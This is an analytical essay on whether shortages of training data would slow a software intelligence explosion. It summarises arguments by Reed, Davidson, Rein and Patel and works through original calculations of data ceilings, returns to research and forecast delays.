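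In an interview with Transformer, Reed applied the argument to AI research itself, which includes skills such as coordinating dozens of projects and producing chips. He imagined every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wearing a camera and narrating their work. In his scenario, collecting enough recordings would take months, the first attempt to use them would fail, and such delays could add several years to a takeoff. Chip production is a poor example for a software intelligence explosion, which needs no new chips, but a better one for the period afterwards, when AI has to expand the physical economy.

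### Bradley and Rein on existing data

Reed credits earlier versions of his view to Herbie Bradley, an AI researcher who wants forecasters to model spending on data separately. Reed quotes Bradley's advice not to "model AI labs as a black box separate from the world". He also draws on Bradley's point that jobs change as AI takes over parts of them, so the data for automating the next task may not exist until AI is doing the previous one.

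A separate term for data spending would matter most in a fast takeoff. It would let a forecast model algorithms accelerating while data purchases grew only with budgets and outside experts' available time.

David Rein, an AI evaluation researcher, replied to Bradley that a good enough algorithm could use existing data. If so, buying more data matters mainly while learning algorithms are poor, and a forecast of better algorithms already accounts for the problem.

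Rein's reply is plausible where a learner can work out the missing steps. Someone who has only a finished spreadsheet can often infer how its author built it and test that guess by building another. AI could do this for millions of spreadsheets. But if a factory's engineers found by trial and error that one machine works best at an unusual temperature, and left no trace of this in writing, no algorithm can recover the temperature from text.

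Reed's total of zero is also rarer than he implies. People start most jobs with a description, some related experience and a little practice, and then learn quickly. Reed and Rein therefore disagree partly about how much of each job depends on unrecorded facts, and nobody has measured that share.

### Whether a learning method transfers

Rein and Davidson both rely on a much more efficient way of learning, and making current models larger would not provide it. Dwarkesh Podcast puts the number of words a person hears and reads before adulthood at about 200 million, while frontier models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Under the Chinchilla formula, even a model with infinitely many parameters would reduce the data needed for a given loss only about tenfold. (The unrounded 2022 values give a factor of about 8.5, and those of Besiroglu and colleagues about 7.)

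Davidson sees four ways to improve sample efficiency. Researchers could improve training from scratch, make models better at learning within a single long session, generate synthetic data from a small amount of real data, or search on a massive scale for an entirely new approach. He is unsure about the first because it isn't clear how much the sample efficiency of training has improved so far. He expects some combination of the four to reach human level, since human brains already learn that efficiently.

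A commenter on *Dissolving the deep learning sample efficiency gap* expects human-like learning to need more compute of some kind. If so, a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could reduce the data it needs only by running fewer or smaller learners.

Davidson thinks a method developed on computer tasks would also work in a hospital or a factory. He distinguishes trained skills from the methods that produce them. A network trained on chess can't play Go, but AlphaZero's learning algorithm mastered both. Researchers designed the transformer for text and later used it for images, sound and robots. The human brain evolved for a life of hunting, but people also use it for mathematics.

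His first two examples, AlphaZero and the transformer, don't fully support his argument. AlphaZero can learn any game with exact rules because it can play against itself as often as it likes, which a surgeon or a manager can't do. The transformer works on many kinds of data but usually needs a great deal of each kind. Both methods carried over to new fields, but neither learns a new field from a few examples. An efficient method would need a further step to stay efficient on unfamiliar work.

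The brain is a better example, since people do learn new subjects from little data. But it developed in the physical world and was later applied to abstract problems, while Davidson's method would have to go in the opposite direction. People also designed school subjects, tools and jobs so that other people could learn them, which makes human learning look more general than it might be. These are reasons to expect imperfect transfer, but they don't show that transfer would fail. Davidson also points out that a laboratory would deliberately aim for transfer, which evolution did not do.

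### How a laboratory could test for transfer

Reed doubts that automated researchers could tell a good learning algorithm from a bad one without real problems to try it on. He asks how a future version of Claude could know from the score on a presidential test that it had made its successor better at running for president.

Davidson proposes a way to test a learning method without using the final task. A laboratory would develop the method on some digital tasks, such as mathematics and programming, then measure how quickly it learned very different ones, such as World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software and complicated government computer systems. The laboratory would also test the method on a few real jobs, and keep revising it until it learned everything quickly.

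This answers part of Reed's objection, because the laboratory doesn't need a reliable test for every profession if it can check learning speed on many tasks with clear results. His presidential example is about a particular skill, which is much harder to measure than learning speed. A laboratory also has real work of its own, and Reed concedes that Anthropic benefits from being its own customer in programming and, to some extent, in marketing, communications and law.

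But the test becomes less reliable each time researchers revise the method after seeing how it did on the "unfamiliar" tasks, because those tasks become part of what they are optimising for. To know whether the method generalises, they would need a steady supply of new kinds of task. AI could write many of them, though tasks from the same AI may share features that real work lacks.

The other weakness is that digital tasks tend to give quick, clear feedback and let a learner start over after a mistake. A method could learn a thousand such tasks efficiently and still do badly when results arrive after six months and nobody agrees on what caused them. Only trials on real work with slow feedback would reveal this, and each trial would take as long as the work itself. A laboratory could run many trials at once, but if it needed five successive rounds of revision at six months each, testing would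 take two and a half years.

The development of self-driving cars resembled AlphaZero's but has taken decades, because safety and practical constraints limit how fast each version can learn, according to a case study by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor described in Transformer. A more efficient learner would need fewer rounds of learning, but each round might still take as long.

### Patel's case for learning through deployment

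Patel thinks experience on the job will be the main driver of progress after AI reaches human level. Copies of an AI system would work throughout the economy, and the developer would regularly combine what they had learned into one model. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion" and thinks it could happen even without further algorithmic progress, according to his summary in Zvi's *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*.

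In Davidson's account, the automated laboratory improves in isolation and then learns other jobs. Patel argues that AI improves by doing those jobs, so progress depends on customers from the beginning. His evidence is that people make hundreds of small judgements at work that depend on their company and colleagues, and nobody could prepare a separate training programme for each. He describes a biologist who has to decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. A developer could easily train a model to do that, but would have to repeat the training for every laboratory's way of preparing slides.

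This is a strong argument that AI needs to learn on the job before it can replace most workers, but a weaker one that AI research can't accelerate first. A laboratory can observe its own researchers and keep records of their work, so its AI systems could learn the local details of AI research without outside customers.

Patel also expects diminishing returns from deployment. The first thousand AI consultants would learn a great deal, but the millionth might rarely see anything the others had missed. In December 2025 he thought AI might need another five to ten years to learn on the job as well as humans do, with rivals copying each advance. He therefore didn't expect any company to pull far ahead by getting there first.

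By August 2026 Patel put more weight on the advantage of an early lead. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning*, he predicts that the best model will attract the most demanding work and learn the most from it. Anthropic used its Mythos model internally for about four months before releasing it to the public. Under Patel's assumptions, that would mean losing four months of experience to competitors, a loss that a developer would have to weigh against the benefits of automating research in private.

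### Recording people at work

Davidson also expects AI to need data from workplaces, but only after the explosion and in much smaller amounts. He estimates that 1,000 people in each job could record their screens and wear cameras, which would give AI about 300 years of experience in that job in four months. For skills specific to one position, AI would have to follow the one person who holds it, like an apprentice.

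In four months, 1,000 people working full time would produce about 670,000 hours of recordings. Reed's guess for learning programming without the internet is at least 10 billion hours, about 15,000 times as much. Most of the difference comes from assumptions about the learner. Reed had current methods in mind, while Davidson assumes that the explosion has already produced an AI that learns at least as efficiently as a person. If it hasn't, four months of recording would not be nearly enough. Transformer notes that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for present training methods.

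The estimate also adds up experience that people have in parallel. A thousand people recorded for four months provide 300 years of work but no complete year-long project. The recordings would include the beginnings of some long projects and the ends of others. That may be enough for an AI that can connect them, but the recordings would rarely show how a particular early decision turned out.

Some companies have started to collect such data from their own staff. *After Automation* reports that Meta is installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes for AI training.

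Davidson is more uncertain about whether other firms would refuse to share their data than about how long recording would take. A company's private data may protect it from competitors, and an AI trained on that data could end up working for those competitors. Companies that sell AI to businesses now compete by promising never to train on their customers' data.

Davidson thinks a high enough price would persuade many firms to sell, since AI trained on their data could create far more value than they could alone. An AI company could also pay in shares. But in a footnote to the analysis on Forethought's newsletter, he gives an example of how bargaining could fail. Three companies in the sandwich industry each make $1 a year. If all three sell their data, the industry makes $9. If only two sell, it makes $5, and the third company takes $4 of that because the AI still needs its data. When all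 three sell, at least one must get $3 or less, so that company would do better by holding out. The other two would then share $1, less than the $2 they made before. All three would gain from an agreement to sell together, but each has a reason to break it. Davidson isn't sure how realistic the example is.

An exclusive arrangement avoids some of this conflict. The AI company trains a separate model on one firm's data, and only that firm can use the model. The firm keeps its advantage, but AI learns more slowly because nobody pools the data. The firm also has to trust the AI company, and its employees may refuse to train their replacements. Davidson is less worried about privacy law, since firms already share sensitive data with cloud providers, though he accepts that it could cause delays in heavily regulated industries.

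Dwarkesh Podcast predicts that AI developers will offer discounts to customers who let models learn from their work, and may withhold their best models from those who refuse. Customers would have a reason to resist, because replacing a model that has spent months learning about a company would be like firing an experienced employee.

Davidson expects competition to push firms to adopt AI, because a firm that refuses will struggle once a rival has adopted it. His estimate of about a year therefore covers only competitive industries. A public agency or a local monopoly could hold back its data for much longer without losing customers.

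## How far forecasts move when the data term changes

Tom Davidson would be surprised if data problems more than doubled the length of a software intelligence explosion, while Reed thinks they could add several years to a takeoff. Neither tested his view in a model, and none of the timeline and takeoff simulations described so far has a setting for the supply of data. The three calculations below are therefore original arithmetic based on published parameter values. They show how much an assumption about data changes a forecast, but not which assumption is right.

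### Published runs that come close

A few published results vary an assumption about data. Cotra reweighted her horizon lengths, which barely moved her median date. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model estimates how much compute an AI system needs before people can no longer tell its writing from a person's. Correcting the Chinchilla formula brought the model's dates for transformative AI forward, according to an automatically generated summary of *Now THIS is forecasting*, a forum post about the model.

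Suppose a developer scales the model and its training text together to cut the reducible loss, the part of the loss above E, to a tenth of its starting value. This takes about 410,000 times the compute with the exponents that Besiroglu and colleagues fitted, and 2.9 million times with the unrounded 2022 exponents.

Data also enters one parameter of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden. They run simulations with different distances between the first fully automated research and the point where software can improve no further. To estimate that distance, they list possible gains of 4 to 14 orders of magnitude beyond the efficiency of human learning, then cut the upper figure to 10 in case some gains overlap. About 2 to 8.5 of the listed orders come from data:

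- training on more data than a person takes in over a lifetime (10 to 100,000 times)
- training on a larger share of relevant data (3 to 10 times)
- training on better data (3 to 300 times)

In their simulation, r falls steadily to zero as software approaches the limit. An explosion that starts with r at 1.2 therefore stops accelerating after a sixth of the doublings needed to reach the limit. Without the gains from data, the limit would be closer and acceleration would end sooner.

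### A ceiling on fresh text

The first calculation assumes the most pessimistic case, in which a developer has trained a well-balanced model on all the fresh text there is and neither repeats text nor generates more. The developer can then use extra compute only to make the model larger.

At the best balance of size and text, the data penalty in the Chinchilla formula is a fixed share of the reducible loss:

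α/(α+β) = 0.3478/0.7136 = 0.487

The size penalty makes up the other 0.513. If text kept growing, multiplying compute by M would multiply the reducible loss by M^(−αβ/(α+β)), or M^(−0.178). With text fixed, multiplying compute by x shrinks only the size penalty. The two developers reach the same loss when

M^(−0.178) = 0.487 + 0.513 × x^(−0.348)

M is then the growth in effective compute, measured by the compute a balanced run would need, and x is the growth in physical compute that the developer must pay for. For M = 10, the left side is 0.663. Subtracting 0.487 and dividing by 0.513 gives 0.343, so x is 0.343^(−1/0.348), or about 22.

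However large x becomes, the right side never falls below 0.487. The limit on M is therefore

((α+β)/α)^((α+β)/(αβ)) = 2.052^5.609 ≈ 56

The table converts these figures into years using two rates of compute growth. One is 4x a year, the low end of a 2024 estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, and the other is 2.6x a year, the rate in METR's model.

| Growth in effective compute | Physical compute needed with text fixed | Years at 4 times a year (text growing → fixed) | Years at 2.6 times a year (text growing → fixed) |
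|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 3.4 times | 0.8 → 0.9 | 1.1 → 1.3 |
| 10 times | 22 times | 1.7 → 2.2 | 2.4 → 3.2 |
| 30 times | 530 times | 2.5 → 4.5 | 3.6 → 6.6 |
| 50 times | 72,000 times | 2.8 → 8.1 | 4.1 → 11.7 |
| 56 times | no amount is enough | 2.9 → never | 4.2 → never |

After text runs out, compute alone can add at most as much progress as about three years of ordinary growth at the faster rate, or four at the slower one. The slowdown is easy to miss at first. If physical compute grows fourfold a year, effective compute still grows 3.4-fold in the first year, then 2.5-fold in the second, 1.9-fold in the third and 1.3-fold in the fifth.

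The ceiling depends only on the exponents, not on the constants A and B. Besiroglu and colleagues give each exponent a standard error of 0.02, and raising or lowering each by that much puts the ceiling between 41 and 81. The unrounded 2022 values give 51, even though they imply a very different demand for text.

The starting point matters more. A developer that had been overtraining, with 100 tokens per parameter instead of 20, could still benefit from making the model larger, and would have room for a 350-fold gain over its starting level. Getting more out of the same text also raises the ceiling, which grows with roughly the square of the effective amount of text. If better training makes each token as useful as five, which is about the most that Kim and colleagues expect from regularisation and ensembles, the ceiling rises 27-fold, to about 1,500.

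A software innovation that makes each parameter more useful therefore works like a larger model and runs into the same ceiling, while one that doubles the value of each token raises the ceiling about fourfold. Ho and colleagues couldn't tell from past models which kind had dominated, so their evidence doesn't show whether past trends would take a developer past the ceiling.

The calculation also covers only pretraining loss. It leaves out reinforcement learning, which has its own inputs, and how useful a given loss is. Its formula may also extrapolate poorly. *Skaling* (2026) compares the Chinchilla formula with a newer scaling law, and the newer law predicts unseen runs better in most of its tests. In one set of runs, when both laws were extrapolated to bigger models, as the calculation here does, the Chinchilla formula's error was about three times the newer law's. A law in which the size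 and data penalties interact would give a different ceiling, perhaps a very different one.

### The share of progress that came from outside data

The second calculation concerns r, the returns to software research, which credits research with gains that came from better data. Suppose that a share s of past software growth came from data that the laboratory got from outside, such as purchased text or the work of paid experts, and that this source stops growing. Research produced only the remaining 1 − s, so the value of r that applies during an explosion is

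(1 − s) × r

Acceleration requires s to be below 1 − 1/r, which is 17% if r is 1.2 and 50% if r is 2.

A small contribution from outside data would reach the lower threshold. If software efficiency tripled each year, a sixth of that growth on a logarithmic scale is a factor of 3^(1/6), or about 1.2. Outside data that improved efficiency by 20% a year would therefore have been enough to lower r from 1.2 to 1.

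The next table also shows how this changes the odds and the pace. Davidson and Houlden spread r evenly on a logarithmic scale between 0.4 and 3.6, which gives the chance that r exceeds any given value. For the pace, the table uses their median values, in which software recently doubled every three months and full automation speeds this up eightfold. Each doubling then takes 2^(p(1/r − 1)) times as long as the one before, with medians of 0.3 for p and 1.2 for r before the correction. Losing the outside data also makes the first doubling 1/(1 − s) times as long. For simplicity, r stays constant during the run.

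| Share from outside data (s) | r needed for acceleration | Chance that r is that high | Time for ten doublings of software |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1 | 58% | 3.2 months |
| one sixth | 1.2 | 50% | 4.5 months |
| one third | 1.5 | 40% | 7.2 months |
| one half | 2 | 27% | 15 months |
| two thirds | 3 | 8% | 5.5 years |

In the second row, r is exactly 1 after the correction, and software still improves about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, in four and a half months. Ten doublings would take two and a half years at the recent pace, so progress could be several times as fast as before without accelerating. For a forecast of the first year after automation, the size of s matters more than whether r passes 1.

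In their experiments, Patel and Han attributed about two-thirds of recent pretraining gains to data, but s is probably smaller because it includes only gains that a laboratory could not have produced itself. Their figure also includes gains from better filters, which are a product of research. No study has measured the gains that belong in s separately.

The published r may already exclude much of the effect of purchased data, because the estimate starts from image recognition, where researchers mostly competed on the same labelled photographs. Purchased data is more likely to affect a later adjustment, in which Davidson and Houlden raise r by about 45% for improvements after pretraining, because fine-tuning depends on such data. If that whole adjustment came from data that could no longer grow, the median r would be 1.2/1.45, or 0.83.

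In his review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guesses that software improves tenfold a year. Using that rate instead of threefold would make r about 2.1 times as high, but a similar correction applies here. If outside data accounted for the entire difference between the two rates, s would be 1 − ln 3/ln 10, or 52%, and the correction would cancel the whole increase.

Outside data may keep growing at its old pace instead of stopping, but this makes only a small difference. If s is one third and automation makes research eight times as productive, software would improve at 5.3 times its recent pace from research alone, and at 5.7 times if outside data also kept growing. In a model with no data term, the figure would be 8.

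### If AI supplies that data

In the opposite case, automated researchers take over the outside suppliers' work. Let k be the share of the lost contribution that they replace, and suppose it grows with research effort like everything else in the model. Then the value of r that applies is

(1 − s × (1 − k)) × r

If AI can fully replace outside data (k = 1), r returns to its published value and the data problem disappears from the calculation. Partial replacement may be enough for progress to accelerate. If r is 1.2 and half of past progress came from outside data (s = 1/2), AI has to replace two-thirds of that data. If s is one-third, it has to replace half. If r is 2, it has to replace only a quarter, even when s is two-thirds.

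AI could also be better at this work than the suppliers were. If k is 1.5 and s is one half, r rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and the pace of progress doubles after 10 doublings of software instead of 20. In Epoch AI's review, Ho raises the possibility of a laboratory setting off an explosion just by building better reinforcement learning environments. He doesn't know how far this could go, and notes that improvements in data might also depend on ever larger training runs.

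The same assumption about s can therefore make an explosion less or more likely, depending on k. If s is high and k is low, the laboratory depends on people outside it, whereas if both are high, its most productive kind of research has just become automatic. Both sides of the debate cite evidence that data drove past progress, but that evidence is consistent with both cases.

### Handicaps that stay constant and handicaps that grow

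The third calculation compares the constant handicap that Forethought expects, with every step taking perhaps 50% longer, with a handicap that grows. Only the growing one can end acceleration. Suppose that data problems make each doubling h times as long, relative to the one before, as it would otherwise have been. Acceleration ends once h reaches

2^(p × (1 − 1/r))

If r is 1.2 and p is 0.3, this is 2^0.05, or 1.035, so a handicap that grows by 3.5% with each doubling of software is enough to stop acceleration. If r is 2, the handicap has to grow by 11% per doubling. The 12% given earlier for an r of 1.2 assumed that doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace of research, which makes acceleration sharper and harder to stop.

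The table starts from the same median values as before, with a first doubling that takes 11 days when there is no handicap.

| Data handicap | 10 doublings | 20 doublings | 30 doublings | Length of the 30th doubling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.2 months | 5.5 months | 7.1 months | 4 days |
| Every doubling 50% longer | 4.8 months | 8.3 months | 10.7 months | 6 days |
| Grows by 3.5% per doubling | 3.8 months | 7.5 months | 11.3 months | 11 days |
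| Grows by 10% per doubling | 5.0 months | 14 months | 31 months | 66 days |

After ten doublings, the constant handicap of 50% and the one that grows by 10% have delayed progress by almost the same amount, so someone who measured only the total delay could not tell which was under way. By the thirtieth, the explosion with the constant handicap is still speeding up, while the one with the growing handicap has slowed to a doubling every two months. The length of successive doublings would be more informative than the total delay, because with the growing handicap each one takes about 6% longer than the last. But measurements of software efficiency are far too noisy to detect a 6% change.

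A handicap may also grow for a while and then stop growing. Davidson expects this of the paradigm tax, the extra work needed to teach AI systems methods that no person has written about. If the handicap grew by 10% per doubling for ten doublings and then stayed constant, 30 doublings would take 15 months instead of seven. Davidson would start to be surprised by a delay of about this size, roughly a factor of two, but progress would still eventually accelerate.

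Losing outside data combines both kinds of handicap. If s is one third and r was 1.2, the first doubling takes 50% longer, and the handicap then grows by 9% with each further doubling, because all improvements must now come from research and they get harder to find. Davidson's argument for a constant handicap depends on AI replacing most of what outside data used to contribute. He expects this to happen, but if it doesn't, his argument doesn't support the conclusion about acceleration.

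### Data beside the other uncertainties

Thomas Kwa's model for METR can convert some of these results into dates. He assumes that AI could do between 25% and 50% of AI research in January 2026. At the midpoint, 37.5%, the ratio of automated to remaining work is 0.6. For 99% automation, that ratio has to reach 99, a 165-fold rise. In his model, this requires effective compute to grow by a factor of 165 raised to the power 1/v, where 1/v is between 1.5 and 4.2. At the midpoint of that range, 2.85, effective compute has to grow about two-million-fold.

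Kwa starts with software efficiency growing fivefold a year and compute growing 2.6-fold, for a combined 13-fold a year. If both rates continued, AI would reach 99% after 5.7 years, in 2031, about a year before his published median. If a third of the software growth came from outside data and that contribution stopped at the start of 2026, the combined growth would be 7.6-fold a year and AI would take 7.2 years to reach 99%, a delay of about one and a half years. If the share were two-thirds, the growth would be 4.4-fold and AI would take 9.8 years, a delay of about four years. Both delays would be somewhat longer with the slower growth in compute that Kwa expects after 2029.

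The ceiling on fresh text has a much larger effect. If total effective compute could grow only 56-fold, automation in this version of the model would level off at 71% and never reach 99%. This assumption is extreme because it supposes that no software gain makes the data go further, and it ignores reinforcement learning.

Other parameters move forecasts at least as far as the milder data assumptions. The AI Futures Model has a parameter for whether each doubling of the length of tasks that AI can complete is easier than the last. Kwa reports that this parameter can move the date when AI fully automates coding from 2028 to 2049, and he considers task length too poorly defined to settle the parameter's value. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) puts full automation of coding about three to five years later than the team's previous model did, largely because the team now expects less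 help from AI before that point.

| What changes | Milestone | Effect on the date |
|---|---|---|
| Whether task length grows faster than exponentially, AI Futures Model | all coding automated | 2028 to 2049 |
| The team's own revision of December 2025 | all coding automated | 3 to 5 years later |
| How quickly ideas get harder to find (β raised to 0.9), METR | 99% of AI research automated | 2032 to 2034 |
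| Outside data behind a third of software growth stops | 99% of AI research automated | about 1.5 years later |
| Outside data behind two-thirds of software growth stops | 99% of AI research automated | about 4 years later |
| Effective compute can grow only 56-fold | 99% of AI research automated | never |

The rows use different milestones, and those about data come from a simplified version of Kwa's model, so only the rough sizes of the shifts are comparable. A partial loss of data moves the date by about as much as an ordinary revision of a forecast. A modeller could reasonably leave that loss out of a timeline whose error bars already span a decade, as long as readers know the error bars don't include it. Adding a hard ceiling, however, gives a forecast a possible outcome that no other parameter in the table produces.

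Besides data, the largest uncertainty about takeoff speed is how much faster research becomes when AI takes it over. Davidson and Houlden allow for speed-ups from twofold to 32-fold. Without any data problem, ten doublings of software take 13 months at the low end and about 25 days at the high end, a 16-fold difference. Raising s, the share of past progress that came from outside data, from zero to one half makes them take about five times as long, and raising it to two-thirds about 20 times as long. The two effects multiply, so with a twofold speed-up and s at one half, ten doublings take five years, twice as long as before automation.
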